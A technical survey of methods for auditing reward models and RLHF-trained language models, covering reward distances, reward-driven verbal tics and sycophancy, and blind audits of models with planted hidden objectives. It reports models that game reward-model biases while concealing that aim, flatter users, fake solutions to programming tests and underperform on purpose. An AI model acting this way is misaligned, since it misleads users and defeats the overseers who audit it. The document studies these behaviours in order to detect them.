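If the four kinds of answer in the citations example are equally common, the length-only and citations-only rewards have a correlation of 0 and an EPIC distance of 0.71. The distance between the length-only reward and the one that gives a point for each feature is 0.38. If the sample contains only the two kinds of answer in the log, all these distances are 0. EPIC removes the harmless ambiguities, but it can detect the harmful ones only if the auditor supplies outputs that distinguish the rewards.

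Before EPIC, researchers usually tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behavior. Gleave and colleagues point out that a bad reward can pass this test. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes as good, acceptable and terrible, and the learned reward swaps the last two. The agent will choose the good outcome whenever it is available. If the environment changes and that outcome becomes unavailable, the agent will choose the terrible one. EPIC would detect the swap before then if the sample included all three outcomes.

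They also proved that if someone optimises one reward perfectly instead of the other, the loss is at most proportional to the distance D times a factor K. K measures how much more often any step occurs under the resulting policies than in the sample. If a policy learns to write something that the sample lacks, K is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This is a serious limitation for language models, because reinforcement learning can make rare outputs common.

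*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC on other grounds. EPIC's guarantee covers only policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards, whereas real training usually stops short of an optimum. EPIC can also report a distance between two rewards that rank every policy in an environment identically, such as the two rewards for clarifying questions while thanks and complaints are equally common. STARC measures remove this distance by using the environment's actual responses, and they bound the loss for any pair of policies. EPIC's independence from the environment can still be an advantage, because those two rewards stop ranking policies identically when users become less polite. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this independence leads EPIC to evaluate learned rewards on steps unlike their training data, where their values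 are inaccurate.

An auditor could use such a distance to compare a reward model with a proposed explanation of it, such as a regression formula. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models produced by different techniques, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when the reward models are built on the same language model, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models.

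### What more access settles

Scoring texts chosen by the auditor is the most direct way to tell correlated features apart, because the auditor can write combinations of features that the log lacks. It also removes the doubt about the optimiser, at least when the question is about the reward model itself. But some features cannot be changed without changing others, and this method cannot separate their effects.

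Logs that include losing answers may already contain the missing combinations. For example, a long answer without citations that scored badly would rule out the length-only reward. If the logs lack these combinations, the auditor can sample answers from several models or ask for unusual combinations, such as a two-sentence answer with sources. Asking for them changes the prompt as well as the answer, and a reward model may score citations higher when the user has requested them, so the auditor should also score the new answers under the original prompts.

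A few examples of each combination may not be enough. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that its guarantees can be weak if the comparisons vary little in some combination of features, even when every response has some chance of appearing. It also offers no guarantee for responses that the starting model never gives. In either case, more prompts of the same kind add little, so an auditor with a fixed budget should spend it on the rarest combinations that the trained model could plausibly produce.

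Anyone with the reward model's weights can score any output, but they can't work out β or the starting model's probabilities from those weights, and both also affect how far a preference spreads.

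## Which rewarded features become habits of the trained model?

Some of a reward model's preferences, such as the one for triple spaces, may never show up in the trained model. But a preference too slight to notice in the scores can still become an obvious habit if the feature is common and the developer trains repeatedly. Researchers therefore disagree over whether to audit the scores or count features in the outputs during training.

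### A small preference over several rounds

Suppose that 10% of a model's responses contain a verbal tic, and that these score half a point higher on average than the rest. With β at 1, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of the tic by e^0.5, or 1.65. If the developer then uses the trained model as the new starting point and trains again with the same reward, the odds rise by the same factor each time:

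| Rounds of training | Odds of the tic | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 45% |

This calculation assumes that each round reaches the best policy for the reward minus the KL penalty, and that the reward model, the prompts and the half-point gap stay the same. It also assumes that the penalty measures drift from the model that starts each round. If it measures drift from the original model instead, the share stays at 15% however many rounds follow. When the reference model is updated each round, four rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.25, so the penalty can be weak over the whole run even if it looks strong in each round.

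Finally, the scores with and without the tic must follow the same distribution apart from the half-point shift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule that doesn't need this assumption. Write p for a feature's share of the starting model's responses, m₁ for the average of exp(r/β) over responses with the feature, and m₀ for the average over those without it. Then

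change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all responses. This amounts to multiplying the odds by m₁/m₀.

A few very high scores can therefore matter more than the average. Suppose that responses without the tic all score 0, while 90% of responses with it score −0.5 and 10% score 3. The tic lowers the average score by 0.15 points, but at β = 1 training multiplies its odds by about 2.6. At β = 10, the odds fall slightly. An auditor who compared only average scores would predict that the odds fall in both runs, which is wrong at β = 1.

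Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how easily a reward model acquires a preference for formatting and what repeated training does with it. They removed the responses with bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected one didn't. To test each reward model, they used 200 pairs per format that differed only in the formatting. The table shows how often the formatted version won:

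| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before this filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Ordinary data would probably be harder to bias, because it also contains pairs in which the formatted response loses. In this experiment, only the added pairs contained the formatting.

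Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model that favoured both formats to train a Llama model by direct preference optimisation. They trained one version on 60,000 prompts at once and another on the same number in three rounds, with fresh responses and a new reference model each round. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the second version used the formats about as often as the first did after all 60,000, and it used them more after later rounds. Training each version took the same number of queries to the reward model, so the second version's extra formatting did not come from more feedback. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new reference models from that of the fresh responses.

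### Rare features and weak penalties

How much a feature spreads depends on its starting frequency, through the factor p(1 − p). At β = 1, a half-point advantage adds 12 percentage points to the frequency of a feature found in half of all responses and 5 points to that of one found in a tenth. Very rare features, such as triple spaces, barely spread.

With a weak penalty, the formula no longer gives this protection. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with β at 0.02, where half a point of reward multiplies the odds by about 70 billion. Even if a feature started at one in a million, the best policy would include it in nearly every response. Actual training stops well short of that policy, and it can directly reinforce only responses that the model produces. A run that samples 100,000 responses at that starting rate has about a 10% chance of producing the feature even once. Best-of-n sampling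 can make a feature at most n times as common.

If a model regularly produces a feature, an audit of scores can predict whether that feature will become more or less common. Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, the share of agreeing answers rose on those prompts and fell on the others. They had measured the score differences on another model's responses, so the prediction did not require the policy's own outputs.

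After reinforcement learning, a model also agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it had before, even though responses that corrected the mistake had the higher average score on most prompts. The score gaps may have been larger on prompts where agreeing scored higher, or the model may have carried the habit of agreeing from those prompts to others.

### Habits that accompany good answers

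A tic can spread without raising the score itself, as length did in the regression example that rewarded only accuracy. Suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for the tic, but 80% of answers with the tic are correct and only 30% of those without it are. Answers with the tic again score half a point more on average. If the tic starts at 10%, four rounds at β = 1 raise it to 22%, and further rounds can't take it past 23%. By then nearly all answers are correct, so those with the tic no longer have an advantage.

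Controlled editing would correctly show that this reward gives nothing for the tic, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the tic will stay rare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that best-of-n selection can amplify a trait that accompanies quality, even when the reward models do not favour that trait in matched pairs.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin metaphors started from the outputs and worked back to a reward. Other developers can repeat its steps:

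1. Count the suspected words in successive models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The numbers did not seem alarming at the time.
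2. Find out where the words cluster. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other settings.
3. Compare the scores of outputs for the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement-learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. One reward stood out, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It gave the outputs with creature words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.
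4. Track the words during training, both inside and outside the rewarded setting. Goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only with it.
5. Search the data that later models learn from. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with the two words. Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.
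6. Remove the causes and count again. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data with creature words.

The second step could not show that the reward was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt itself asked for playful language. The third step is stronger because it compares outputs on the same task, as a regression with a separate intercept for each prompt does. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the creatures with equally playful metaphors and rescoring the outputs, but it doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't report the size of the score difference, which an auditor would need to predict how fast the habit should grow.

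The exponential formula would not predict the spread beyond the Nerdy setting. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only with the Nerdy prompt should not affect responses to other prompts. But the same weights produce the responses in every setting, so changing them for one setting can change the responses in others. An audit that scored only ordinary chat responses with the rewards used for ordinary chat could have missed the cause.

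A model can also pick up a rewarded feature through fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful outputs, some of these mention goblins, and the model then mentions goblins more often. A model fine-tuned on those outputs learns the word directly, even if no reward in its own training favours it. Auditing the current reward model would not reveal a habit acquired this way.

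GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The loop may explain this, but the reward may have contributed directly, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was not to mention goblins or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch the instruction off.

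### Choosing a baseline and a sample

Outsiders may struggle to confirm a tic that is obvious in data from millions of conversations. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to say "goblin" with simple prompts. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were each asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, and they answered "giraffe" or "gorilla" every time. That test also differs from the original problem, which was goblins in metaphors.

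If a tic appears in one response in a thousand, an auditor who reads 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. The auditor needs roughly 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to measure a change in its frequency. Sampling from settings where users have complained would help.

A high count is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the situation calls for, and recommends comparing a model's prose with writing for similar purposes and audiences. By that definition, mentioning frogs often in answers about ponds is not a tic. Comparing two models on the same prompts also rules out changes in users' questions as the cause of a difference.

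Human writing and speech are becoming less reliable as a baseline for measuring a model's habits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", abruptly became more common after its release. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, link such overuse to learning from human feedback. If people adopt a model's favourite words, a comparison with recent human text will understate the model's habit. An auditor can instead compare the model's output with older text or with output from its checkpoint before preference training.

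### Several rewards at once

A harmless reward can become harmful when developers change its weight relative to other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an example from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

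The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. According to a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't describe retraining the model without each change in turn, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

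A hypothetical example shows how a shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering response scores one point lower than a frank one on the main reward and two points higher on the reward from user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the score by 0.2 points. Neither reward has changed, but training now encourages flattery instead of discouraging it. To see the difference, an auditor would have to examine the combined score, calculated with the weights used in training.

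Checking the model's outputs did not prevent the release either. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. People seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so this one partly measured the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

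### Tracking features across checkpoints

If a developer saves checkpoints during training, an auditor can find out when a habit began. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) suggests measuring a behaviour at each checkpoint and using a statistical test for change points to locate the shift. Someone has to choose the behaviour first, so researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to track many features at once.

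Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints. Across 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to solve maths problems, only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew responded mostly to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while those that shrank included features for the people, objects and units in the problem.

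Formatting accounted for most of the early improvement. Strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer inside a particular set of tags, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and use of the tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy without the tag requirement changed much less. When Du and colleagues added the features that grew during training to the starting model's activations, without any training, strict accuracy reached 19.2%. The designers wanted the tags, but a developer who tracked only strict accuracy might have thought the model was getting much better at maths. Its maths did improve somewhat later, when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps.

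About 86% of the features' total growth came in the first 50 steps. If a developer saves a checkpoint only every few hundred steps, an auditor can see that the formatting changed but not when.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They tracked features in the transcripts using an autoencoder built for a different model, without examining the trained model's internals. The reward included 0.02 points for every message sent during certain phases of the game. The model learned to send duplicate messages, as a developer might have predicted, but it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends.

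In both the diary entries and the goblins outside the Nerdy setting, an unrewarded behaviour grew alongside a similar rewarded one. But the diary entries come from a single training run, with no comparison run in which messages were not rewarded, so the model might have become more repetitive for another reason.

Yan and colleagues also compared this run with one in which the model failed to improve. A feature for correctly ending a phase of the game separated the two runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. This early warning is promising, but with only two runs, some feature was likely to separate them early by chance.

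Features also need checking before an auditor relies on them. Yan and colleagues tested whether descriptions of changing features helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. Descriptions based on groups of related features helped significantly in 26 of 29 cases, compared with 9 of 20 for those based on single features and 3 of 14 for those a language model wrote from summaries of the games. People benefited less, as their accuracy rose with 7 of the 12 grouped descriptions they tried and fell by 28 percentage points with another. The excerpts were short, so many contained no example of the behaviour described.

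### When one repair creates another habit

Once developers have found an unwanted habit, they may penalise it in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can encourage a different one, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading open reward model, then repeated the training with penalties of 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens. They ran each version four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those at the higher one:

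| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per hundred tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia, and its confidence predicted less well whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

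The length penalty likely reduced hedging partly because hedges take up words. At 8 points per hundred tokens, an answer loses 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, so the penalty also discourages expressing doubt. Accuracy may have fallen more directly, because a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a fact before stating it. A developer who checked only length would have considered the fix a success.

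A repair can also look successful because the auditor measures it across prompts instead of among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias from reward models. Across all responses to a benchmark's prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the repair. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, so it would favour shorter answers too.

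The outcome also depends on the model being trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of test responses can't guarantee that a repaired reward will work. In their proof, the same repaired reward succeeds with one starting model, shifts the bias to another feature with a second and reduces quality with a third. They therefore recommend trying a repaired reward on at least two starting models, using best-of-n or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the outputs. Such a trial takes much less compute than a full training run and can reveal a new habit before release, but only if someone measures it.

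## Do the methods find criteria that were planted on purpose?

Researchers can measure how often an audit misses an unintended criterion only where they know the right answer, as they do with planted criteria.

Two numbers describe the result of such a test. Recall is the share of the planted criteria that the audit finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of the audit's findings that are wrong. Suppose a judge has four planted criteria, and an audit reports six criteria, including three of the planted ones. The audit's recall is 75% and, if the other three findings are wrong, its false discovery rate is 50%.

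Auditors can catch many false discoveries without planting any criteria, by retesting each finding on new data. But retesting can't reveal a criterion that the audit never reported, so planted criteria matter most for measuring recall. They are a less reliable guide to false discoveries, because a finding that matches no planted criterion could be a real quirk of the model that nobody planted.

An auditor can usually raise recall by reporting more findings, but this also produces more false discoveries. Repeating an audit many times, like testing many edits, will produce some false alarms by chance. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which looks for hidden preferences in language models, therefore reports the share of independent sessions that recover the same preference, rather than counting a single positive run as a detection.

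### Adding a known reward

Wang and colleagues tested the recall of their search by altering a reward model's scores. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. The altered score was

r(x, y) + b · A(y) + noise,

where A(y) is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the size of the planted preference. The random noise stands in for everything else that affects a real score. The same model, with b subtracted instead of added, played the judge that dislikes the attribute.

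In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept b fixed and increased the noise. The language model could still propose the affirmative opening even when the noise swamped the planted reward. They infer that the model does not strictly propose features that separate high scores from low ones. It may also list features that are easy to notice, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. A control with b set to zero would show how many of the correct proposals depended on the scores.

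Another experiment varied how common the attribute was in the sampled responses. Recall was highest when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it, and it fell when the attribute was very rare or nearly universal. The language model is more likely to miss the attribute when it has few contrasting responses to compare. Each condition had only ten runs, so the estimates are rough. For example, eight successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

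These experiments tested only the proposal step. The full search might still find a rare attribute by mutation, as it did with triple spaces, or discard a correct proposal in a later step. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That conclusion is reasonable for features as familiar as lists and headings, but recall may be lower for stranger preferences.

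*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tested a complete procedure on preferences built from known rules. Each dataset had 30 pairs of texts, ten for each of three rules. In one dataset, the rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In another, they were to prefer false, useless and rude answers. A language model proposed principles to explain the choices, and the procedure kept only those that helped a judge reproduce the choices. These often closely matched the rules.

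The step that tested and filtered the principles mattered most. Without it, the judge did no better than chance on the dataset that rewarded bad answers. He and colleagues similarly found that most of GPT-4o's plausible explanations failed when they edited the responses. But each rule decided a third of the pairs, so these rules were much easier to find than a quirk that affects one pair in 500.

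### Four teams and 52 invented biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a blind test of human auditors at Anthropic. The researchers planted the criteria in a trained model, not in a reward model. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. The supposed biases included favouring recipes with chocolate, preferring an unidiomatic naming style in Python code and penalising advice to see a doctor.

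The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. The finished model exploited the held-out ones too. Auditors therefore had to find both the biases and the model's general aim of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, to the model's beliefs about reward models. It also had to identify more than 90% of the biases. The table gives the researcher-hours each team spent before it discovered that the model knew about the invented biases:

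| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilled answers and autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | No discovery | Over 70 |

Teams 1, 2 and 3 all found the objective. Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. The team began the answer with a pretend private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, both of which the team could look up in the training data. The team reached the documents slightly sooner by searching for a made-up name that happened to recur in them, but a real audit could not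 rely on that luck.

Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, for example when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that somebody had trained each odd habit directly. Team 3 also only talked to the model and never used the weights, so its access to the data probably explains much of the difference between the two teams. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so the hours can't be used to rank the techniques.

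The teams also followed false leads. Two investigated why the model treated the year as 2025, which was a side effect of the invented documents. Some looked for coded messages in the population figures and atomic numbers that the model kept inserting. The model inserted them because the documents described reward models as rating them highly.

Team 1's success looked like strong evidence in favor of inspecting a model's internals. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the autoencoder features it activated. One of those features was also active on the invented documents, and reading those passages revealed the answer. Only one in 10,000 documents in the corpus was invented, so someone reading at random would probably have missed them.

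Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler search would have worked. They used a small, openly available embedding model to rank the training documents by how close they were in meaning to the same sentence. The 20th document on the list was one of the invented ones. The researcher on Team 1 had looked through almost 200 features before reaching the right one, partly because of an unlucky choice of word to inspect. The embedding model had no access to the audited model, so the autoencoder's success doesn't show that it revealed hidden knowledge. The autoencoder may only have matched one text about AI behaviour with another.

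The autoencoder did better than embedding search when the auditor had an example of a behaviour but no description of it. A recipe full of chocolate activated relevant features, but an embedding search with such an example usually failed, presumably because the recipe doesn't resemble a document about reward models. The researchers also checked which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. On 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned the invented biases. An auditor could run this check without suspecting anything in particular, although the researchers thought of it only after noticing one of these features.

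Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit documents may have made the game unrealistically easy for the teams with data access. A real reward model's preference for length or triple spaces may not be written down anywhere. The game is therefore better evidence of how well auditors find a description of the criteria than of how well they infer the criteria from outputs. The only team that had to rely on the model's outputs recovered less than a sixth of the list.

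### A public copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same biases in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released the result. Two techniques that had revealed the biases in Marks and colleagues' original model failed on this one. When the original model continued ordinary text about the assistant, 11.4% of the continuations revealed the biases, and when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the transcripts did. Both rates were close to zero for the Llama model.

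An autoencoder that others had trained on the original Llama model gave a more promising result. One of its 20 most active features responded when the copy added population figures, used needless decimals or recommended films, and it also responded to the invented documents. But in the original Llama the feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology, so its usual meaning would not have pointed an auditor to reward models. It is unclear whether an auditor would have picked the feature out, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and did not run a blind game.

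Questioning the model directly doesn't work well either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the copy and the ordinary Llama 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and reward hacking, and found both models' accounts of themselves unreliable. A wrong answer may therefore come from poor self-knowledge or from concealment.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train this self-knowledge. They planted known behaviours in several hundred models and trained a small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. When asked 100 general questions, the copy reported 16 of the 52 biases with the add-on and two without it. It never stated that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would have learned about some of the biases but not their common cause.

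The add-on also reports behaviours that a model was not trained to have. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately, and it reported underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% of responses from models with other planted behaviours.

### Rankings of audit tools

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.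 The table shows some of the 13 set-ups:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
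| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the ability to sample from the model and control the input format. Tools that read the model's internals did less well, though autoencoders helped in a few cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16, but two of the sampling tools reached 15. Steering towards honesty made the results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them.

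In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time on this benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. They used an earlier version of the benchmark, and the best sampling tool now reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be small.

All these figures measure recall, so the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. If nine out of ten guesses are wrong, a developer who acted on every guess would mostly be fixing problems that don't exist.

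The scores also depend on how well the agent uses a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. In another case, the autoencoder found features for the input formats of programming contests in a model that faked solutions to programming tests. The agent saw these features but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

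The ranking depended on how the behaviour had been planted. Half the models had learned it from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. Plain-text continuation with a helper succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models, which implies about 31% on the example-trained ones. On the example-trained models with the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Training on a reward scores a model's outputs without describing the criteria to it, so the example-trained models are probably closer to what an auditor of a real pipeline would face.

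In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules that are easier to check. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited the wrong facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

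When the explanations were truthful, asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool that read its internals. When the explanations were missing or false, the best tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points by estimating how strongly each fact pushed the decision one way or the other. Autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that most of the internal tools mainly detected which facts were present, whether or not the rule used them.

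Autoencoders did much better in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). The planted objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's astronomy and to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The method ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. The right feature ranked first in all six runs, across two model families. But the auditor needs transcripts that show the objective, and finding them may be the hard part.

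None of these benchmarks tested regression on logged scores, controlled editing or inverse reinforcement learning. They are about what a trained model does, so they give little evidence about which method would best find an odd preference in a reward model.

### Are planted criteria easier to find?

Critics object that researchers plant behaviours by training a model intensively on one narrow subject, which may leave clearer traces than a real pipeline would. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* lends this some support. It isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the dominant direction in the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. This might not work if a real pipeline spreads its effects over many directions.

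Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection directly. They planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters, in small models from two families. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Four tools for reading the models' internals still gave very different results depending on the training method.

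The most realistic of the seven methods mixed the quirk into the preference comparisons from one model's original post-training. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those with a quirk added afterwards. Models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs were generally even harder to interpret. A high score on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well a tool would do on natural ones.

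Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are still informative, because a tool that can't recover a simple rule under favourable conditions is unlikely to solve a harder, realistic case. This argument holds if the model with the planted rule is otherwise normal, but many of these models are not.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that planting the rules had damaged them. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and a judge could easily tell their reasoning from the original's. When the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler training method, the logit lens tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank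 correlation 0.76). Some of the failures in *Pando* may therefore come from damage to the models.

Planting a criterion can make it easier or harder to find, and a benchmark score doesn't show which. It is safer to use the scores to compare tools on the same planted models than to read them as success rates for real audits, though even how the tools rank can change with the training method.

Wang and colleagues' injection test avoids the damage by adding a bonus directly to a reward model's scores, which leaves the weights unchanged. But a constant bonus is more consistent than a natural preference. The reward for triple spaces, for example, was positive on some topics and negative on others. A more realistic test would mix a few hundred biased comparisons into ordinary preference data, train a reward model as usual, and run all five methods on it. Zhang and colleagues built similar reward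 models using bold text and lists, but they measured how quickly the models acquire the bias, not whether an audit would find it.

No one has run such a comparison yet, so the evidence for each method comes from a different kind of test. The last two rows of the table cover techniques from the auditing game and its successors.

| Method | Access needed | Known-answer test passed | Known failure |
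|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Scored or ranked outputs | Partly: adjusting for length removed most of the gain from asking a model for more detail (Dubois and colleagues) | Credits length with the effect of an unmeasured quality |
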